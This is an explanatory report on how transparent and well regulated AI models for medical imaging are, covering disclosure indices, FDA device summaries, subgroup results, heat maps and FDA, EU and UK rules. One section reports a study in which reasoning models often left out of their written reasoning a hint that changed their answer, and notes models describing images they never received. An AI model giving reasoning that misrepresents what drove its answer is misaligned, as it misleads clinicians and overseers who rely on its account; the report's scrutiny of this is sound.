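Sellergren and colleagues list eight private datasets that they can't share, including CT, MRI, tissue, skin and retinal images. Some of these are test sets. MedGemma 4B's three largest leads over Gemma 3 4B in image classification were on tissue, skin and retinal images, and all three tests used private data. Outsiders can repeat the public chest X-ray tests, where its leads were smaller, but they have to rely on Google's reported results for the larger gains.

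MedGemma also inherits whatever was in Gemma 3's training data. Sellergren and colleagues say this dataset is so large that it is hard to tell whether it included questions from the general exams they used. They work for the company that made both models, so an outside reviewer has even less chance of finding out.

Commercial products can be even harder to examine. As the comparison of clinical tools showed, the makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate do not disclose their base models. A hospital that buys two products to get independent second opinions could therefore be paying for the same model twice, and both products would tend to make the same mistakes.

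Manufacturers can disclose which model they use, and at least one does. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes Prof Valmed as the first large language model to be formally approved in Europe as a moderate-risk medical device, in 2025. Prof Valmed uses ChatGPT 4.0 to search a curated collection of guidelines and published studies. A reviewer who knows this can look up independent tests of the base model, but not the data OpenAI trained it on.

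### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measurement of what AI companies disclose is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. For the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes/no indicators. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score was 41, but companies did much worse on some subjects than on others:

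| Subject | Number of indicators | Average score | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing and other resources used in training | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model, its tests and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Use and effects after release | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at most three of the 34 points each for training resources. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data, which reviewers need to know to judge contamination. Google and OpenAI were among six companies that scored nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and design.

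DeepSeek and Alibaba both release their models' weights, but they scored only 32 and 26 for transparency. Developers built Lingshu, Hulu-Med and part of NeuroVFM on Alibaba's Qwen models, whose training is largely undocumented.

IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose much more than its competitors do. But the IBM model that Wan and colleagues assessed accepts only text, so a hospital that wants a more transparent model to read scans can't use it.

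The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the researchers made the index stricter and kept only nine indicators unchanged. Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

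The index is a limited guide for hospitals. It covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. Most of its questions about data sources cover only the five largest, so a company could get a full score without disclosing a small collection of medical images. None of the 100 indicators specifically covers how well a model works for different patient groups.

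### What the public summaries of medical devices leave out

When the FDA authorises a device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries of 691 AI devices that the agency had authorised by July 2023. About three-quarters of the devices were for radiology. The table shows how many summaries included each kind of information:

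| Information | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Number of patients or cases | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Separate results by sex, age, race or another characteristic | 8.7% |
| AUROC | 6.2% |
| Demographic make-up of the patients | 4.5% |

The share that reported separate results by patient group rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards, but the share that reported a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, of the summaries for the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 15.5% reported race or ethnicity and less than a fifth gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the device correctly clears).

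*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to check 1,227 summaries and found that 54% mentioned clinical testing. This figure is approximate, since human readers agreed with the model on this point in 81% of a sample. The share of summaries that described testing at several sites rose from 20% to over 50%, but the share with a prospective study, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the cases, stayed at around 10%.

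Very few AI medical devices have evidence of how they affect patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 cleared devices to a registered trial (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). Nine of those trials reported results by patient group, and three had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

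These audits measure what the public can find, which may be less than what the manufacturer did. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial without a link. They found peer-reviewed publications for 12 devices, or 0.9%. Lin and colleagues searched the medical literature by product and company name and found publications for 39.4% of their devices. The gap comes mostly from how each team searched, and is far too large for the audits' different dates to explain.

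FDA reviewers can see evidence that the public can't. For example, a base model's supplier can give the agency confidential information in a device master file without showing it to the device's manufacturer. A poor public summary therefore doesn't prove that the review was poor, but a hospital can't use such a summary to decide whether the device suits its own patients.

Public documents other than the FDA's summaries have similar gaps. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documents of 14 clinical AI products, awarding between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points. The documents for all 14 products included the type of input needed, but those for only five included the source of the training data. HMP Global Learning Network reports that researchers checked both FDA summaries and journal articles for 24 FDA-authorised dementia devices and found no information about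 training or test data for half of them.

### How much an average can hide

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the product's results for that group. Newer studies were no more likely to give results by group than older ones.

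The researchers also calculated the worst result that an overall score could conceal. If the overall sensitivity is *S* and a group makes up a share *x* of the patients with the disease, the lowest possible sensitivity for that group is

$$S_{\min}=1-\frac{1-S}{x}$$

A hospital that has only a product's overall sensitivity can't rule out that the product performs much worse for some groups of patients. For the chest X-ray product Lunit Insight CXR, the average sensitivity across studies was 84%, and women made up 47% of patients. If all the missed cases were in women, the product would have found only 66% of the cases in women. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could miss every case and still have the same overall sensitivity. These are worst cases, and there is no evidence that the product performs so badly for women.

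Publishing results by group helps only if the groups are large enough. Walston and colleagues looked at a tuberculosis study in which 10% of patients had the disease. The study had 1,232 patients, but estimating sensitivity to within five percentage points for each sex would have required about 1,400 men and 1,400 women.

### Do heat maps show what the model used?

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. One way to make it is to cover each part in turn and measure how much the model's score for a disease changes:

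$$h_k=s(x)-s(x_{-k})$$

Here *s(x)* is the score for the whole image and *s(x₋ₖ)* is the score with part *k* covered. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.90. If covering the lower left lung reduces the score to 0.30, that area gets a value of 0.60. If covering the right shoulder reduces it to 0.88, the shoulder gets 0.02. Other methods estimate each area's effect from the model's gradients, which is faster but requires access to the weights.

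The result shows where the model found useful information, but not what that information was. A bright patch over the lung might mean that the model detected fluid, or a tube that doctors had inserted because they already knew about the fluid.

Some heat maps don't show which parts of an image the model relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers. This erased everything the model had learned, so its heat maps should have changed completely. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed, because those methods mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. Other methods, including the widely used Grad-CAM, passed the test.

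A heat map can pass this test and still be imprecise. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. All seven methods located abnormalities less accurately than a human expert, and Grad-CAM, the best overall, fell furthest behind on small or irregularly shaped ones. A heat map that highlights the wrong part of the image may still be faithful to the model, because the model may have used that part. Developers can use this information to find faults. Takeda and Sakai, for example, covered parts of breast ultrasound images and discovered that their classifier relied on printed words.

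A clinician needs something else from a heat map, which is a warning that a particular answer is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study from 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy changed, in percentage points:

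| AI predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. Clinicians might take more care with real patients than they did in the study's online survey, and they might do better with training in reading heat maps. But a manufacturer that presents heat maps as a safeguard should have to show that they work.

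### Does written reasoning reflect how the model got its answer?

A generative model's written explanation of its answer can differ from how it reached that answer, even though written explanations seem more informative than a coloured patch. Gu and colleagues' tests gave a reason to doubt such explanations, since some models described images they had never received.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

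Those models are old and the questions weren't medical, so the percentages may not apply to current models reading scans. But the same situation arises in hospitals, where a request for a scan often names a suspected disease. GPT-5.4's answers about brain scans got much worse when the question contained a false assumption. If the referring doctor's suspicion influences a model's answer but the model's explanation mentions only shadows on the lung, a radiologist could mistake the answer for independent confirmation.

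A model's written reasoning can still be useful when it contains claims that a clinician can check. For example, a radiologist can check a claim that the appendix is swollen by looking at the scan, even if the claim doesn't reflect how the model reached its diagnosis. The reasoning is much less helpful to clinicians who can't read the scan, and they are the most likely to depend on the model.

### Explanation or validation?

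Many clinicians need an explanation before they will trust AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review of hospital AI, cites a survey in which 73.1% of clinicians named a lack of trust, a lack of transparency or bias as a critical barrier. It also cites evidence that opaque reasoning lowers clinicians' confidence even when a system's results are reliable.

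However, confidence helps patients only when it is deserved, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. Marzyeh Ghassemi argued against relying on explanations in a 2021 article with Oakden-Rayner and Beam, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They think current methods can help developers understand a model's general behaviour but can't justify its answer for an individual patient. They prefer thorough validation, and compare AI with paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because it has proved safe and effective, although they only partly understand how it works.

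Validation measures a model's average performance. If a model is right in 95% of cases, a doctor still doesn't know whether the patient in front of them is one of the other 5%. An explanation could in principle show this, but in the study by Jabbour and colleagues it mostly didn't. A confidence score or an "I don't know" from the model can also flag doubtful cases, and researchers can test how reliable these signals are, as Radiology's Last Exam does.

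Validation protects patients only if somebody does it. The hospital AI review cites one survey in which 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed the accuracy of their AI, and another in which about 29% of hospitals that had adopted AI had not done so. A single test also goes out of date when the model or the patients change. De Almeida and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals validate models continuously and share the work across institutions, so that developers and clinicians can tell when a model needs an update and why.

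The evidence favours validation as the main safeguard, but good validation depends on other kinds of transparency. A hospital can't rely on a published test unless it knows which version of the model the researchers tested and on which patients. When a manufacturer offers heat maps but no results by patient group, the hospital should ask for those results first.

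## How does the FDA review a device built on a foundation model?

The FDA authorises a medical device for its intended use, the medical purpose the manufacturer declares. It does not authorise the foundation model inside the device. If one company builds a fracture detector on MedGemma and another builds one on GPT-5, each has to supply evidence about its own finished product. Clearance of either product would not extend to its model, so a third company building a device on the same model would need its own authorisation.

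Some medical software needs no review because Congress has excluded it from the legal definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the exclusions cover patient records, administrative software and some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To be excluded, software in the last group must let the professional check the basis for each recommendation. A tool that answers a doctor's written question and shows its sources may qualify, but software that analyses medical images can't because the law keeps it under the FDA's authority.

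### Routes to market and planned changes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines its route to market:

| Route | When a manufacturer can use it | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Usually moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | The device is safe and effective for its purpose, given suitable controls |
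| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness |

Most of the roughly 1,450 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2026 took the 510(k) route, in which reviewers compare the new device with an existing one on intended use, technology and test results. The new device can use different technology, including a foundation model, as long as this doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A successful De Novo request creates a new category of device. This makes the process easier for later manufacturers, who can then use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with the first one.

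Under these routes, a manufacturer that significantly changes its device generally has to apply again, which would be slow for software that needs frequent retraining. In 2022, Congress authorised an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a fracture detector every year on images from new scanners and release each version only if it finds at least 92% of fractures in a fixed test set. The manufacturer could then send a version that finds 93% straight to hospitals, but not one that finds 90%. A version that also detects lung nodules couldn't go straight to hospitals either, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

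### Detection software and generated reports

The FDA has cleared detection software derived from foundation models. In 2025 it cleared Aidoc's software for flagging rib fractures, and in September 2026 it cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay. That same month, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI but had not yet authorised any generative AI device.

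Detection software is easier to review than software that writes reports because it gives a limited set of answers. The manufacturer of a fracture detector can collect scans with known diagnoses and count the errors. A generated report can mention any finding in any words, so no manufacturer can test every possible report. Even if a report could cover only 20 findings, each present or absent, there would be 2²⁰ (about a million) possible combinations, before counting differences in size, location or wording.

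A foundation model can therefore reach hospitals more easily inside a familiar type of product. If a developer attaches a classifier to a vision encoder so that the software returns only a score for each finding, reviewers can assess it much like older detection software. For products that companies can get cleared today, linear-probe comparisons of encoders may be more relevant than tests of report writing.

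One clearance seems to contradict HHS's statement. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that on 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc, a company whose AI agents follow up with patients between visits. The 510(k) clearance, K253281, covers a narrow function that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, the language model talks to the patient, while the medical decision follows fixed rules that always give the same result for the same information.

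That design may explain why HHS did not count UpDoc's product as a generative device. If so, a manufacturer can use a general model in a cleared product by keeping the model out of the medical decision. This would be hard to do in imaging, where the model is mainly used to interpret the scan.

### What a Breakthrough designation gives a company

Several generative imaging tools have a Breakthrough designation, which the FDA gives to devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The company gets earlier and more frequent discussions with reviewers, and priority when it applies for authorisation. The designation doesn't permit the company to sell the device, which must still meet the normal standard of evidence.

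Aidoc has a designation for First Read, which interprets chest X-rays and drafts reports. MedTech Dive also lists a similar tool from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, and a tool from Modella AI that analyses tissue images together with clinical data. Harrison.ai, the developer of Harrison.Rad, received a designation in November 2026.

To get a designation, a company only has to show a reasonable expectation that its device could work. A hospital can take the designation as a sign that the FDA considers the medical need serious and the idea plausible, but it is weak evidence that the device is accurate.

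### A discussion paper, not guidance

The FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. This 30-page discussion paper, which includes 26 questions for the public, is the agency's most detailed account so far of how it might review generative devices. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose policy changes. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

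Formal guidance could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA published a similar paper about AI devices in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy through individual decisions. The first change control plans appeared in 2020, two years before Congress authorised them. The first generative devices reviewed could also set precedents, but companies may be reluctant to go first. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive.

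In the paper, the FDA starts from the position that manufacturers should test the final device as they intend to deploy it, not the foundation model alone. This approach gives medical models no automatic advantage over general ones. A manufacturer could describe its model's medical training in an application, but would still have to show that the product works.

### The risk grid

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts. At the lowest level it provides information, such as a patient's risk of heart disease. At the second level it directs someone to act, at the third it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest it acts alone. The second scale measures how serious the consequences could be if someone relies on a wrong output.

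Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, an international standard for medical devices that considers both how likely and how severe harm is. Greater independence makes harm more likely because people have fewer chances to catch a mistake.

The paper's examples, as Innolitics describes them, show that both scales matter:

| Function | What the software does | Consequences of an error |
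|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises | Less serious |
| Whether to go to hospital with chest pain | Advises | More serious |
| How to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin | Advises | More serious |
| Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Prescribes on its own | Less serious |
| Clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Starts the orders on its own | More serious |

A manufacturer could not lower its rating by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. The FDA would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, because a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling a patient what to do. Sending either too many or too few people to hospital would count as a harm.

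Image reading is harder to place on the grid. A draft chest X-ray report might count as information if a radiologist checks the image before signing, although missing a collapsed lung could have severe consequences. The same software would be riskier in a clinic without a radiologist, because the doctor might not notice an error. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA asks specifically about tools for generalists instead of specialists, and about measurements that users can't check. Two companies could therefore face different demands for the same model if they name different intended users.

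Covington's lawyers note that the FDA's framework does not explain which generative functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes. Until the FDA clarifies these points, a manufacturer can use the grid to think about risk but not to plan a study.

### Ten elements of benchmarking

Testing would begin with benchmarks that involve no patients. The FDA compares this stage to the exams that doctors take before they practise, and proposes ten elements. A manufacturer would test those that suit its device's purpose and risk:

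| Group | Element | What the FDA would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Escalation | Recognises emergencies in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Scope | Resists manipulation and stays within its purpose, without refusing too often |
| Safety | Uncertainty | Admits doubt and defers to clinicians |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task performance | Follows current guidelines and accounts for drug interactions |
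| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Asks follow-up questions and doesn't settle on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers and measurements | Calculates doses, converts units and notices implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Uses language that patients understand and doesn't encourage overreliance |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Gives consistent answers when a question is repeated or reworded |
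| Generalisability | Patient groups | Works across demographics, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agents | Taking actions | Plans safely, notices tool errors and asks a person before irreversible steps |

Many of these elements cover weaknesses that may not show up in an accuracy score. Models in Radiology's Last Exam gave wrong diagnoses with high confidence, which the FDA would treat as a safety failure. GPT-5.4's answers about brain scans changed when the question named the wrong disease, so it might do badly on reliability. The general models that accepted wrong outlines from medical tools would have trouble with the last element.

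The list seems to have been written with chatbots in mind. Innolitics' account of it includes no separate element for finding abnormalities on images, the task on which general models have been weakest. Image reading would presumably come under task performance. For a radiology product, the manufacturer would need to make image reading the largest part of the test.

The FDA also recognises problems with public benchmarks: contamination, scores already near the maximum, and questions that may not represent real patients. Manufacturers would have to set their methods and pass marks before testing. The people who grade the answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer.

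The same independence rule would apply to an AI judge. The NYU study's HealthBench grading would probably fail it, because the judges were also among the models being graded. A manufacturer that builds on GPT could still use another company's model as a judge, but it would need to show that the judge agrees with medical experts.

### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

A device that passes its benchmarks may still fail in a hospital, where scans are incomplete and users are busy. The FDA therefore describes five ways to confirm its performance in clinical conditions, in order of increasing rigour and exposure to patients:

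1. In a retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the device on real data from past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device processes current cases, but its outputs stay hidden from the doctors treating them.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases.
5. In a prospective study, researchers follow new cases, sometimes with random assignment.

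The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. The second method suits software that reads scans, but the third would be of little use. The Michigan team's test of NeuroVFM during a week of routine care was similar to a shadow deployment, because the results did not influence treatment. Such a test uses an ordinary mix of patients and scanners without putting patients at risk, but it can't show whether radiologists would notice the device's mistakes or accept them.

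Some outputs have no single correct answer, so the FDA also has to decide what to compare a device with. It suggests either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The choice could determine whether a device passes. In the blind test at the American College of Radiology's meeting, participants accepted only 79.6% of radiologists' reports, so a device that had to match a typical radiologist would need a score somewhere near that level. Many individual radiologists might not meet a standard based on a panel's consensus.

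### Accepting more uncertainty before approval

The FDA's most consequential question may be whether to accept more uncertainty before authorisation if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that open-ended and adaptive systems may be hard to evaluate fully before they go on sale.

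A simple calculation shows why. If a device makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no such errors in *n* test cases is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a device makes serious errors at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent test cases falls below 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A manufacturer therefore needs about 300 cases without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be confident that it is below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a device that reads 100,000 scans a year would make about 100 serious errors.

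The FDA mentions three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for a gradual decline in performance. But if clinicians reviewed a random 1% of those 100,000 scans, they would expect to find only one of the 100 errors. Manufacturers could find more by concentrating on cases where the radiologist changed the draft or a later test contradicted it.

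Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a model in one group of patients, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues while hospitals use the device and can reveal rare failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has promoted this idea since 2024 and sells related services, but its point about rare failures is sound. The main drawback is that a device whose risks are still uncertain influences some patients' care.

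The trade also depends on manufacturers doing the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience they don't always do so. Lenz points out that FDA guidance already allows data collected after launch to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for some of its monitoring ideas.

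A pilot programme called TEMPO already goes further by letting companies launch some digital health products without the usual prior authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

### When another company changes the model

A manufacturer that uses a frontier model over the internet may not control when the model changes. The model's developer can change how it refuses requests or formats its answers, or replace it. The FDA authorised the finished device, so the manufacturer is responsible for the effects of a change it did not make and might not know about.

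Change control plans don't easily solve this because the manufacturer has to describe planned changes in advance. Although it can promise to test every new version on the same 400 scans and accept only those that score as well as the original, it can't describe what the other company will change. Hall Render's lawyers call this an unresolved problem with using the plans for generative AI. The FDA suggests that manufacturers could repeat the original benchmarks after a change and compare the results. It also asks which changes they could handle through their own quality systems.

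Innolitics proposes running a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes to the model. The test is useful, but it detects a change only after the new version is in use. A hospital that reads 10,000 scans a year processes about 27 a day, so a new version could affect that many patients before the next test. The test could also miss a change that affects only rare diseases or unusual scanners.

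Preventing the change would be safer. The FDA asks about contracts and technical controls that would do this, and Hall Render advises companies to negotiate fixed versions, notice of updates, rights to audit the developer and a plan in case the service fails. A contract can still expire, and the developer may stop offering the old version. The manufacturer would then have to validate a replacement and perhaps apply to the FDA again.

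A manufacturer that downloads an open-weight model avoids most of these problems because it can keep using the authorised version. This is a strong regulatory reason to choose MedGemma over GPT-5.4, but Gemma 3 has the same advantage because it comes from open weights rather than medical training.

### What a device master file would and would not solve

Closed models also create a problem during the first review, because manufacturers may know very little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not want to tell them. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary foundation model device master file.

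The FDA already accepts confidential master files from companies that supply device makers. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to how drug capsule recipes are handled when she spoke to MedTech Dive. A gel capsule maker may want to keep its recipe secret from drug companies, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess a drug that uses the capsule.

The developer of a foundation model would send the FDA a file on the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures, results on health benchmarks and for different patient groups, safeguards, and commitments to announce updates. The FDA would keep the file confidential. With the developer's permission, a device manufacturer could refer to it in an application, and reviewers could read it alongside the manufacturer's own evidence.

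For a manufacturer building on a closed model, the file would solve some problems and leave others:

| Problem | Would a master file help? |
|---|---|
| The developer won't share technical details with the manufacturer | Partly, because the FDA could see them but the manufacturer still might not |
| Reviewers suspect that test cases were in the training data | Yes, if the file describes the data in enough detail |
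| Several manufacturers have to answer the same questions about one model | Yes, because they could all refer to the same file |
| The manufacturer has to prove that its device works | No |
| The developer changes the model without notice | Only if it has promised to give notice and keeps the promise |
| The developer withdraws the authorised version | No |
| A hospital wants to know about the training data | No, because the file is confidential |

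In the first row's case, if reviewers learn from the file that a model did badly on children's X-rays, they might ask the manufacturer for more tests on children without being free to explain why. The manufacturer could do those tests, but it would have been cheaper to know about the weakness before choosing the model.

A larger obstacle is that model developers may not take part. The FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A capsule maker depends on drug companies for its sales, but medical device makers are probably a small share of a frontier developer's customers. The leading developers publish very little about their training data, and a master file would be voluntary, whereas European law requires documentation. Innolitics thinks developers could use the files to attract medical customers, since manufacturers would prefer a model that makes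 FDA review easier, but this incentive would be stronger for a company that already wants those customers.

Developers of medical models could also benefit from master files. Google might be able to use one to tell the FDA the sources of MedGemma's private training scans and the kinds of patients scanned, without making those details public.

### What commenters told the FDA

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, among others, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

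The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business group, supports the general approach but wants clearer limits. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber asks the FDA for objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would put the same product in the same part of the risk grid. It also warns that if a small difference in rating leads to much stricter requirements, companies will design products to fall just below the boundary. Foundation model developers are among the Chamber's members and contributed to its comments.

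The Chamber objects to testing an AI system's general "competency". It would prefer tests of the specific tasks a device has to perform. The Spanish medical exams support this view, since a pass was weaker evidence of ability for a model than for a person. For imaging, a test of whether software finds collapsed lungs on a hospital's own X-rays would be more useful than a broad medical exam.

The Chamber also disagrees with the FDA's suggestion that tools for patients may carry more risk because patients often can't recognise a wrong answer. It thinks the risk rating should depend on what happens after the software gives its answer, including whether a qualified person reviews it. By that logic, an explanation of a scan that a patient discusses with a doctor the following week would need less evidence than advice to change a medicine immediately.

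Radiologists and device makers had disagreed in an earlier consultation, after an FDA advisory committee met in November 2024. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the American College of Radiology asked the agency to update its review routes for generative AI. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, replied that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient.

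Some patient advocates want the FDA to look beyond the products the paper covers. Luis Gil Abinader, policy director of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions even when companies don't market them for health. Patients can already upload scans to general chatbots, and stricter rules for medical devices would not change that.

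The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight based on risk. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups also want technology companies, not doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. This doesn't settle which company should be responsible for a device built on a closed model. The device manufacturer chooses the intended use and applies to the FDA, but only the model's developer knows what went into the model and when it will change.

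## What do the European Union, the United Kingdom and China require?

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on those models, but the information is too general to show whether a model suits a particular kind of scan. Most of the EU's AI rules for medical devices won't apply until August 2028. The UK is still working out how its existing rules apply to generative products, and China has announced plans for guidelines on devices built on large models.

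### Two European laws for one device

Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that supports diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa at least. It moves up to Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Any device in Class IIa or above needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state authorises to check products.

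The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Only devices that manufacturers can certify themselves, such as some in Class I, may fall outside the category, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Almost all software that interprets scans is therefore high-risk, whether it runs on a general or a medical model. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), which summarizes the EU's official guidance, says the high-risk label doesn't move a device into a higher class under device law.

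Article 13 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to give users, such as hospitals, instructions that state the device's purpose, its accuracy and how they measured it, known circumstances that could cause harm, and how staff should oversee it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the training data and give results for particular groups of patients. This would be a clear improvement on the FDA's public summaries, few of which include results by group. But the instructions go to users, so researchers and patients may not see them, and manufacturers may disagree about when such results are "appropriate".

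### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and delayed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These are the main dates for a company building a device on a foundation model:

| Date | What happens |
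|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties began for developers of new general-purpose models; developers of older models have until August 2027 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which high-risk duties it will limit because device law gives equal protection |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

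A device on sale before August 2028 has to meet the high-risk rules only if its manufacturer later makes a significant change to its design. Selling a single unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same design. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid replacing the foundation model inside. The 2030 deadline limits this advantage for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

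Device makers wanted to comply with one law instead of two. During the negotiations, Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The final text left them in Section A. MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, now sees a separate revision of device law as the main way to change this.

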